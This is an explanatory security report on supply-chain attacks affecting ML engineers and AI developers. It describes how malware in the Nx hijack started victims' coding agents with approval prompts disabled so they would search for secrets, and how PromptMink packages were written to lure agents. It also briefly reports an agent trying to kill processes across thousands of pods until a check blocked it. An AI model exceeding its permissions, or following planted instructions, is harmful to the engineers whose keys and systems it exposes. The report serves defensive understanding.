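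The worm's successors have reached AI packages. On 11 May 2026 a wave known as Mini Shai-Hulud infected over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of them the official Python library of the French AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM (2026). At the end of April, security companies had also reported malicious versions (2.6.2 and 2.6.3) of `lightning`, the package for PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organising training code. The compromise did not extend to PyTorch itself. In August a variant called ChainDrop spread through hundreds of npm packages.

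Early on 7 October, someone using a maintainer's name added malicious files to the repository of Tensorlake, which sells cloud services and isolated environments for running code. About a day later, the project's own release job published version 0.5.144 of its npm package, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). This version contained a worm that ran as soon as npm began installing the package. The worm stole npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys and the settings of AI coding tools, then tried to republish every package the victim had permission to publish.

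The worm also wrote task files into any repository it could reach, so that opening the project in Visual Studio Code or Claude Code could start it again. It repeatedly checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and if the victim had revoked it, the worm ran code supplied by the attacker, probably to destroy data. A victim who instinctively revoked the token from the infected laptop could therefore make things worse. It seems safer to switch the laptop off and then revoke all credentials from a clean machine.

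### Trusted publishing

In March, TeamPCP could release LiteLLM from any computer because it had the project's PyPI token. Trusted publishing replaces that token with a short-lived signed statement of identity. Maintainers tell PyPI which build job in which repository may publish the package, and PyPI lets that job upload when it presents the statement. A poisoned scanner running in a separate job would have found no publishing token to steal.

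Trusted publishing does not protect a project if the attacker controls the publishing job. Ultralytics already used it when the poisoned cache put a miner in its release, and LiteLLM had adopted it before October. Attackers can also bypass it with old tokens that are still valid, as the second pair of Ultralytics releases showed. Projects should still use it, because stealing a token is easier than taking over a pipeline, but they need to protect the pipeline as carefully as they would a token.

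### Signed provenance

Provenance is a signed record of how someone built a package. It lists the repository, the code version and the job that produced the file. Many projects create these records with Sigstore, a public signing service that ties each signature to a job's identity. A user can then check that a file on npm or PyPI came from the project's pipeline.

If LiteLLM's users had required provenance in March, they would have rejected both malicious versions, which someone had uploaded from outside the pipeline. The May attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites, shows the limit of requiring provenance. An attacker proposed a change to one of TanStack's repositories, and the job that tested the proposal saved malicious files in the build cache, much as at Ultralytics. TanStack's genuine release job later restored those files. The malicious files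 took the job's short-lived publishing identity from the build machine's memory and used it to publish infected packages.

The hijacked TanStack packages had valid provenance records, which correctly identified TanStack's repository and release job as their source but could not show that the job was running an attacker's code. The Tensorlake worm itself created Sigstore provenance for the packages it infected, so a green tick beside a package can't rule out a worm.

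The October LiteLLM release falls between these cases. The build records for its Docker image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. The image would have passed a check for a valid signature but failed a stricter check that the source was BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM has since stopped keeping a long-lived key for signing images, which leaves less for a thief to take but would not have stopped the hijacked pipeline from signing the October image.

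### Revoking every credential at once

Aqua's slow clean-up in early March probably made the LiteLLM attack possible. The company replaced its credentials gradually after the first intrusion, and some old ones kept working for a few days. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua said the attacker could have used one of these to read the new secrets as the company issued them.

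It is safer to revoke all the old credentials first, then issue new ones from a machine the attacker has never accessed. This interrupts releases and may break live systems, so teams prefer to replace credentials gradually. They also need a list of every credential and someone to confirm that each old one has stopped working. LiteLLM had spotted its leaked master key in May, and the only step it missed was confirming that the key no longer worked.

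Individual engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale. After the August 2025 hijack of Nx, a build tool on npm, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. By then npm had removed the malicious versions.

### Waiting before installing a new version

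Most hijacked releases are removed quickly. An engineer who never installs a version less than a day old would have avoided every one in this table.

| Malicious release | Date | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | December 2024 | About 12 hours |
| Nx, eight versions | August 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026 | About 45 minutes, or at least two hours according to Sonatype |
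| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 21 October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 as a Docker image | 21 October 2026 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

Some installers, including uv (a faster alternative to pip) and pnpm (an alternative to npm), can enforce the wait with a setting that ignores releases younger than a chosen age. The setting also covers dependencies, which matters because many people get LiteLLM as part of another package.

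Waiting one day is not always enough. The fake torchtriton package stayed on PyPI for five days, so waiting a week would be safer for ordinary updates. Waiting does not protect against moved tags like those of trivy-action, which made new malware look like an old version. Projects can avoid that problem by referring to the code's hash instead of a tag. Docker's `latest` tag has a similar weakness because it points to whatever the publisher released most recently.

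Waiting also relies on somebody else finding the problem. McMahon caught the March attack because he installed the malicious version within minutes of its release and because the malware had a bug. If everyone waited a week, there would be fewer such accidental discoveries. Security companies scan new packages without waiting, though, and Sonatype says its tools blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within seconds. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but automatic scanning seems to be why a delay can work even if many people adopt it. A delay would be less likely to protect against malware that did nothing for its first two weeks.

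### When the new version is a security fix

Delaying updates leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer. In April 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw in its proxy's key check that let outsiders inject commands into the proxy's database. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7 as the first safe version. The project published its advisory on 20 April, and GitHub added the advisory to its global database on 24 April. Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw on 26 April, according to VPNCentral's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild* (2026). The attacker immediately targeted the tables that hold provider keys, though Sysdig saw no confirmed use of stolen keys.

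A team that began a seven-day wait when the advisory appeared would still have been running the vulnerable version that day. The first attack on marimo came in under ten hours, so even a one-day wait would have been too long. LiteLLM argues that AI agents make this worse, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. In late 2026 it announced a private registry that would distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them.

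The risk of the delay depends on where the software runs. If Hanna uses LiteLLM only as a library in her own scripts, outsiders can't reach the flaw in the proxy, so waiting adds little risk. A proxy that is open to the internet needs the fix the same day. But a team shouldn't exempt every release labeled a security fix, since an attacker who can publish a release can also write its description. Someone on the team can read the advisory, confirm which version contains the fix, and lift the delay for that version alone. Until then, the team can take the proxy off the public internet.

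## Coding agents that install and run code for the engineer, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that runs the commands the model produces. If an engineer asks one to get a paper's repository working, it can clone the code, read the setup instructions, install whatever is missing and run the scripts, trying again when something fails. The commands run under the engineer's account, so they can read the same keys and tokens that a malicious package could.

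Packages run code in the same way whether an engineer or a coding agent installs them. But when an agent does it, the engineer loses the moment before pressing Enter when she might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) argue in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that this unplanned safeguard has kept careless installation from being disastrous.

### Approval prompts and who reads them

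Many agents ask before they run a command, but users can turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of those rules covered every command that starts Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can do whatever the engineer who runs it can.

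Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands.

An agent with an engineer's permissions can also do damage without an attacker. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand Kubernetes pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands.

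### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the package names it invents, and register them on PyPI or npm. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

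The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). It prompted sixteen models with popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and with requests that a language model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

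An invented name is useful to an attacker only if it will come up again, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. According to IT Brew (2025), 43% of the names came back every time.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models in 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because correct import statements were counted as invented packages when the module and the package had different names, as with `cv2`. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026),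 eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives a model reference material before it answers, cut that to 11.5%.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Few people seem to have tried this, as only 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months. One of the 25 is known to have carried malware, though Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. His list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months. It did not visibly attract registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

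If every invented name were equally likely to come up, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would have pointed to a name someone registered during that period, usually with no sign of malice, based on these figures. The risk from one installation is small, but it adds up for an agent that installs packages all day. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

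Both studies measured models that answered from memory. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but it gets no error once an attacker has registered the name. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged in the output of local coding models were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

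An invented package name can also spread by copying. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that one such name, react-codeshift, reached 237 repositories in January 2026 through AI-generated "skills", files of instructions that people give to their agents. An agent that follows such a file installs the wrong package without inventing the name itself.

### PromptMink

Attackers can also write a package so that an agent will choose it. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a campaign that ReversingLabs named PromptMink. Over seven months it used 60 npm and PyPI packages, in more than 300 versions, arranged in two layers:

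1. A bait package offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware. Its documentation praised how well it did the job.
2. The bait listed many dependencies. Most were popular and genuine, but one or more contained the malware.

When npm removed one malicious dependency on 7 October 2025, the attackers republished the same code under a new name that day and changed the bait package to depend on it. The bait package kept whatever reputation it had built up.

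Early versions of the malware collected files containing settings and keys. Later versions added the attackers' SSH key to the list of keys accepted for login to the victim's account, and by March 2026 they also copied entire projects, including source code.

On 28 February 2026, a change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus model as co-author added one of the bait packages to a cryptocurrency-trading program. The credit shows that Claude helped write the change, but not whether Claude or the human developer chose the package. In the other known case, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, wrote that a bait package had a function it needed.

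Pezo infers from these two cases and from the boastful documentation that agents "might have been" the real targets. The inference is reasonable, though there are only two cases and the same documentation could attract a hurried person. He also points out an advantage of targeting agents: attackers can test the bait on a model before they publish it.

ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that The Hacker News (2026) connects to the fake job interviews known as Contagious Interview. The attackers resembled the group in several ways. They used a hosting provider the group often uses, targeted cryptocurrency developers, used similar server addresses and kept working on one package for months. The packages also overlap considerably with earlier campaigns that researchers have tied to North Korea. The attribution is plausible but not proven, since anyone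 can rent the same hosting and many thieves want cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* also equates the group with APT37, or Reaper, but Pezo's report does not support that.

No ML engineer is among the known victims. However, an agent working on a training script picks its packages in much the same way.

### Malware that starts the victim's own agent

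On 26 August 2025, attackers hijacked Nx, a build tool that developers downloaded 4.6 million times a week. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes the hijack as one of the first supply-chain attacks to use AI tools already on the victim's computer. When installed, the malicious versions ran a script that looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If the script found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and gave it a written request to search the disk for wallets, keys and similar files.

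The script then used stolen GitHub tokens to post the data it had collected to public repositories, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. BeyondMachines, a security news site, cites Wiz's count of over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files leaked.

The malware already had the victim's permissions, so it could have searched the disk without a coding agent. Using an agent let the attackers describe what they wanted in ordinary language, and they reworded the request in later versions, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this with the older practice of abusing trusted programs already installed on a machine because they attract less suspicion.

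Reviewing approval prompts carefully did not protect engineers, because the malware launched the agent with its own settings. Configuring npm not to run packages' installation scripts would have kept the malware from starting when people installed Nx.

### Tool servers that update themselves

Engineers often connect agents to tool servers, which are small programs that give an agent access to services such as a database or a search engine. Most of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Many run on the engineer's laptop, where a launcher such as uvx downloads the server and its dependencies and then starts it.

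The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 reached Callum McMahon, who discovered it, through his code editor, Cursor. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* gives his account. Cursor automatically loaded one of FutureSearch's own tool servers, which was mostly out of use. The server needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so uvx fetched the newest one. McMahon had not asked for LiteLLM, and nobody had tricked a language model into installing it.

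He then asked Claude to find out why his Mac had frozen. When Claude saw part of the malware's encoded command, it insisted the command was its own, because Claude Code also encodes some of the commands it runs. A person watching a list of running programs could make the same mistake. After more questions, Claude found the malicious package in a download folder that McMahon says he would never have searched, and within two minutes it had reproduced the attack in a container.

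FutureSearch moved its tool server to a remote machine, where a poisoned dependency can't read files on anybody's laptop. An engineer who needs a local server can pin its packages, and can edit the editor's settings to remove servers she no longer needs.

### Whether agents could be safer than people

An agent could check how old a package is, who maintains it and whether its signature is valid before each installation. People rarely repeat such tedious checks every time. ITPro's *‘Slopsquatting’ is a new risk for vibe coding developers* quotes a further argument that, once somebody identifies a new trick, updating one model can spread the defence to all its users.

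So far, coding agents seldom check signatures or build records unprompted. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, had three models install six research programs from supercomputing and quantum computing. Some copies came with valid signatures or build records, some with ones from the wrong issuer, and some with none. The assistants opened these files before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and they never verified a signature. An approval step made no difference. In a smaller test, three stronger models did no better at verification.

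Shan wrote the harnesses for the experiment, so commercial products might behave differently. The experiment also had no comparison group of human engineers, who might have checked just as rarely. In Shan's earlier count, only 2 of 30 such projects published signed releases, so the engineers would probably seldom have had much to check.

Bagmar and Saraf tested commercial coding agents in nine combinations of harness and model, planting twelve kinds of trap in projects' setup files. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings but seldom objected to an untrusted package index. Extra indexes are hard to treat as suspicious because they are common. PyTorch's index for GPU builds appears in over 10,000 public requirements files. The harness mattered as much as the model. In one test, changing only the harness lowered the detection rate from ten out of ten to nine out of thirty.

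Asking the agent to be careful helped only with the danger named in the request. A fixed program that checked names, sources and versions before every installation closed most of the gap. Such a program seems a better basis for optimism than the model's own judgement, and Shan likewise concludes that verification belongs in the harness. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends such a check between an agent's proposal and the installation, but finds that existing controls do not reliably cover that step. It also warns that a second AI model reviewing the agent's work may miss the same problems.

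Human reviewers are a weak baseline for judging automated checks, at least when they have to approve one command after another. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

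Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people may take less care in a test environment than on their own laptops. The commands were also visibly dangerous, whereas a command to install a malicious package looks like any other installation, so an automated reviewer may miss it too. Still, the gap is so wide that approving every command by hand is hard to defend as the main safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

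### Sandboxes and what they leave exposed

A sandbox limits what any of an agent's commands can reach, even when nobody is watching. *YUL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking the packages that agents choose, describes sandboxing as common practice. Firm figures on sandbox use are harder to find than figures on approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. This extra work probably puts many users off.

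The table compares a sandbox with two other precautions. It assumes that the sandbox has internet access but none of Hanna's credentials.

| Route | Approving each command | Refusing releases less than a week old | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker registers an invented name | Only if she notices the name | Yes, for the first week | Protects her keys, but not files she puts inside |
| PromptMink's bait package | Unlikely, since the package looked useful | Not reliably, since the attackers kept packages available for months | The same |
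| Nx malware that starts an agent | No, since it switched the prompts off | Yes, since npm removed it within hours | Only if she installed Nx inside the sandbox |
| A tool server that fetches new malware | No, since the editor starts the server | Yes, if the launcher applies the rule | Only if the tool server also runs inside |

Sandboxing an agent is particularly hard for ML engineers because much of its value to them is in submitting training jobs and reading the results. Hanna can't let an agent do this without giving it access to the cluster. She could give it a separate identity that can start small jobs in one project but can't read the company's checkpoints, with a credential that expires the same day. A malicious package could still misuse that identity, but it would not get her SSH keys or her browser sessions.

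## Who attacks ML engineers, and whether they are more exposed than other developers

Most of the attackers in these incidents seem to have wanted something they could sell or spend, such as passwords, cryptocurrency or computing time. Investigators have tied some of the largest attacks to particular groups using evidence from malware, servers and the attackers' own boasts. Some attackers were researchers running tests, and others remain unidentified.

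### TeamPCP

There is strong evidence that TeamPCP hijacked Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026. The group claimed both attacks, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that the malware contained the group's name and that the same encryption key appeared in the Trivy and Checkmarx attacks.

In late August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and took payment in cryptocurrency, according to Martin's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026). Police believed the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations in government, academia and business, and that the group had stolen over half a million credentials, according to ramimac.me's transcript of their press conference,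 *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

TeamPCP is a loose group, which a Google analyst described as a "peer community of individually-skilled actors" (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). In May someone published the source code of the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm, and TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest attack. Since then, finding the worm's code in a package has been weak evidence that TeamPCP put it there. The contest scored entrants by downloads of the packages they compromised, so an AI package scored no higher than an equally popular library for building websites.

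Google says the group made money from stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Some victims later faced extortion, according to a July FBI advisory cited by Reuters. One partner, ShinyHunters, kept the stolen data and began demanding ransoms for itself, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Червь Shai-Hulud и выдумки ИИ*, which retells a WIRED investigation. Through such deals, a thief who steals an ML engineer's keys by chance can pass them to someone who knows what they give access to.

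Google also had an undercover analyst in TeamPCP's private chat. It used what he learned to warn cloud providers, who cancelled stolen tokens before the hackers could use them for extortion. Some victims may therefore have avoided extortion more because of Google's spying than because of their own precautions.

### The axios hijack and Amazon's report

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, an attacker hijacked axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a week. For about three hours, its malicious versions also installed a second package, which ran code during installation that put a backdoor on the computer.

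Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that has sought money since at least 2018. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*. The backdoor was a new version of one the group had used before, with the same unusual label in its messages to the attackers' server and the same hiding places on disk. Someone had also connected to that server through a VPN address that UNC1069 had used earlier. Other people could have used the same VPN, so the shared backdoor is stronger evidence.

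Amazon then linked the axios attack to three earlier attacks on npm packages: typo-crypto in March 2025, and debug and chalk that September. It announced the link in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which MeriTalk's *Amazon links North Korea to open source software attacks* dates to 29 July 2026. Amazon calls the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet, among other names. It was the first to make the link publicly and has "medium confidence" in it, based on similar code, servers and methods.

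Few people downloaded the malicious typo-crypto, and Amazon thinks the group was practising. For debug, chalk and axios, the group tricked a trusted maintainer into giving it access, then released malware as a routine update. Amazon cites Wiz's estimate that the debug and chalk releases affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

None of these packages is an ML tool. Amazon considers the motive financial, and SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet* notes that the group is known for malware that steals cryptocurrency. Investigators attribute the fake job interviews and, less firmly, PromptMink to North Korean operators under other group names. Those campaigns also targeted cryptocurrency.

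North Korean operators also reach a wide range of companies. *Inside the Machine*, by cyberwarrior76, summarises a talk by Vangelis Stykas, a security researcher who spent 22 months inside the servers of one such operation and used its files to identify 1,640 affected companies in 57 countries.

### Researchers who publish test attacks

JFrog concluded that researchers and bounty hunters had made most of the malicious-looking models it found on Hugging Face. Birsan's dependency-confusion packages were authorised tests. The person who uploaded torchtriton also claimed to be looking for vulnerable companies, but took people's SSH keys.

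Investigators usually have to infer intent from what the code does. A model file that opens a calculator is almost certainly a demonstration, but one that opens a reverse shell could come from a researcher or a criminal. ML also attracts security researchers because it is fashionable and has new software to break. A count of malicious uploads may therefore overstate criminals' interest in ML engineers, although a researcher's careless test can still harm the person who runs it.

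### Which attacks were aimed at AI work

Trend Micro says that TeamPCP's March campaign "did not specifically target AI infrastructure". It believes the group moved from one developer tool to the next and reached LiteLLM in the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* paraphrases Google as saying that the group primarily targets "AI environments and software dependencies". The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to, since nearly every program has software dependencies.

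The malware supports Trend Micro's reading of the March attack. It searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including keys for language models but also database passwords and wallets for ten cryptocurrencies. It particularly targeted machines that help run the Solana cryptocurrency network.

The group has since taken more interest in AI tools. SecurityBrief US reports Google's finding that the group hid files in coding assistants' project folders to make the assistants run its scripts. Google's team also saw malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent, in early 2026. But web developers use these tools too, so the attacks were not necessarily aimed at people who build AI.

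| Attack | Aimed at AI work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Yes | The name was useful only against people installing PyTorch's nightly version |
| ShadowRay, from 2023 | Partly | The attackers looked for Ray clusters, but mainly to mine cryptocurrency |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Yes, if the company's allegations are true | An intern allegedly tampered with model training |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Unclear | The package was for AI, but a miner can earn money on any computer |
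| deepseeek and deepseekai, 2025 | Yes | The names exploited interest in DeepSeek |
| debug and chalk, 2025; axios, 2026 | No | They are general JavaScript libraries |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably not at first | The attackers arrived through Trivy and took every kind of secret |
| Mistral's Python library, May 2026 | Unclear | A worm spreads to whatever packages a stolen token can publish |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes, at least partly | The malware sought AI providers' keys, and the attacker tested which models stolen credentials could open |

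Attackers have begun to value AI credentials and GPUs. But two of the widest-reaching attacks, one on axios and the other on debug and chalk, had nothing to do with AI.

### Why ML engineers might be easier to infect

ML engineers differ most clearly from other developers in their use of model files. For years they have loaded models saved with pickle, a format that can run code when a file is opened, whereas web developers rarely open data files that can do this. Still, there are few confirmed victims, and PyTorch's weights-only loading now stops most such files from running code.

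ML engineers also install new software often, sometimes from extra package indexes or as nightly builds. But JavaScript developers may be more exposed to malicious packages. In the axios attack, npm ran the malicious code as soon as it installed the package, whereas code in an ordinary Python wheel usually doesn't run until someone imports it. Mini Shai-Hulud also infected far more packages on npm than on PyPI.

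ML researchers routinely run strangers' code. Security researchers do too, and North Korean operators exploited that habit in 2021. Most other developers probably run such code less often, though job applicants run it whenever an interviewer sets a coding test.

An ML engineer's credentials can also make her a more attractive target. At the $3 to $4 an hour that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for an A100, 100 GPUs cost $14,400 to $19,200 for a 48-hour weekend. A thief who mines cryptocurrency on them would earn much less than that, but he would still profit because someone else pays for the GPUs. If she uses a shared GPU server, he may also be able to steal from her colleagues.

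Attackers may also break in through AI software more often in future. Google's analysts wrote that attackers have not breached the core defences of the leading models, so they target the libraries and connectors around those models, such as LiteLLM.

### Why they might not be

SC Media's *Google had undercover analyst inside TeamPCP hacking group* lists OpenAI among the organisations affected by TeamPCP's campaign. The malware that infected two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 came through TanStack's JavaScript libraries, so avoiding pickle files and nightly builds would not have prevented the infection.

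Attackers who want as many victims as possible will usually choose the most popular package they can hijack. LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, has less than a quarter of the weekly downloads of axios, a JavaScript package for making HTTP requests. Many ML engineers also use JavaScript tools, so some of their exposure comes from software unrelated to ML.

Infostealers take whatever they find. The thieves who stole data from Snowflake's customers used passwords from old infections and didn't need to know the victims' jobs. Amazon says some malicious packages now try to avoid security researchers by checking for signs of a real developer's computer, such as a believable username, a history of local files and a long time since the last restart. A web developer's laptop would pass these checks as easily as an ML engineer's.

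Attackers can also gain access to a large amount of code through an ordinary developer tool. According to Krebs, a GitHub developer installed an infected coding extension in May, and TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's repositories as a result.

### What the available numbers can't settle

Counts of leaked secrets don't by themselves show whether ML engineers are more exposed than other developers. Wiz counted AI companies with leaked secrets, but showing that they are more careless than others would require the same search at other software companies of similar size. GitGuardian found that leaks of Weights & Biases keys more than doubled in 2025, but the service may also have gained users.

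Surveys of habits have a similar problem. Everyone Digregorio and colleagues asked about loading model files had loaded or shared models before, so the answers don't show whether other developers would have been more careful. Anthropic's figures on how often people approve permission prompts cover Claude Code users in general, not ML engineers separately.

Counts of malicious packages are even easier to misread. AWS's *Security research* lists such packages by registry and date, so anyone comparing ML packages with others would first have to sort them by purpose. A single campaign can also dominate the total. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes people flooding npm with packages to earn cryptocurrency rewards. Those packages would inflate the JavaScript count without showing that any developer's password had been stolen.

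A fair comparison would follow ML engineers and other developers at the same employers, with the same security software, over the same year. It would need to record:

- how many people in each group ran malicious code, leaving out harmless tests;
- how many packages, models and repositories they used, to separate risky habits from sheer volume;
- how many working credentials were on each machine, and what those credentials opened;
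- infections on GPU servers as well as laptops, since ML engineers run much of their code there.

If 2% of other developers and 3% of ML engineers had a malware infection each year, the study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few employers have that many ML engineers, but a security company could combine data from many customers.

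### The chance of infection and the damage afterwards

Even if ML engineers are no likelier to be infected, an infection may cost their employers more. The expected loss is the chance of an infection multiplied by the average damage it does. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Chance of infection in a year | Average damage | Expected loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developer | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
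| ML engineer | 3% | $500,000 | $15,000 |
| ML engineer with safer habits | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| ML engineer with less access | 3% | $50,000 | $1,500 |

In this example, limiting what the engineer's credentials can access helps far more than making her as careful as other developers. The real figures could be different, and an average is a poor guide to a rare theft of something irreplaceable. But ML engineers could plausibly differ from other developers much more in the damage an infection does than in how often they are infected, because some can reach expensive GPUs, private training data and algorithmic insights from one laptop.

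A machine-learning student with an account on one departmental server may have less to lose than the CircleCI engineer whose session gave an intruder access to customers' keys. The maintainer of a package like axios can unintentionally expose thousands of companies. An employer deciding whom to protect first should therefore look more at what each person's accounts can open and publish than at whether their job title mentions machine learning.

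## How far intrusions at AI developers got in 2026

Four intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 give some idea of what an attacker can reach from the first machine they compromise at an AI developer. Two were at OpenAI, one at Mistral and one at Hugging Face. The intruders got much further at Hugging Face than at the other two companies. None of the three reported losing the weights of a private model, but luck or the intruders' own aims may explain some of what they left alone.

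### OpenAI replaces its signing certificates twice

On 31 March, one of OpenAI's automated build jobs downloaded and ran the hijacked version of the axios library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job signed the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and had access to the signing certificate.

A Mac uses a developer's certificate to check who made an application. Apple also scans applications for malware and approves those that pass, a step it calls notarization. With access to OpenAI's signing system, hackers could have made fake OpenAI applications that Macs would accept as genuine, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). (The news site has no connection with the library.)

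OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, and other mitigating factors it did not name. If the job's steps had run in a different order, the malware might have taken the certificate, so OpenAI sensibly treated it as stolen. The company worked with Apple to stop notarization of new software signed with the old certificate, then gave Mac users until 8 May to update before cancelling it. Cancelling it immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine copies of ChatGPT or opening them for the first time.

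The company blamed two mistakes in the job's settings. The job referred to third-party code by a movable tag instead of a hash, the same weakness attackers had used to spread malware through trivy-action earlier that month. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have blocked the axios release, which was available for about three hours.

Six weeks later, malware from the hijacked TanStack packages infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorized access to "a limited subset" of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The malware stole some credentials from those repositories, but OpenAI says the malware took no other information or code.

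OpenAI had started to fix the March problem by then. It was phasing in a minimum package age and software that checks where new packages come from on employees' machines, but had not reached these two devices. The company says the new settings would have prevented the download. The minimum age would probably have helped more than the software, because the hijacked TanStack packages had valid provenance records.

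The affected repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows applications, and the company also lists its Android keys as affected. It does not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials. It replaced them as a precaution and had to re-sign all its applications, and Mac users had to update again, this time by 12 June. In March the malware had landed in a job that needed a certificate, but in May it reached these repositories through two employees whose roles OpenAI doesn't describe. Anyone who can read a repository can also read the secrets that colleagues have left in it, including those she doesn't need.

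To contain the intrusion, OpenAI isolated the two devices, ended login sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code, which would have made it harder for anyone with a stolen credential to tamper with a product. It saw no misuse of the credentials and no sign that the intruder had returned.

Neither statement mentions model weights. In both, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, which would normally include the weights.

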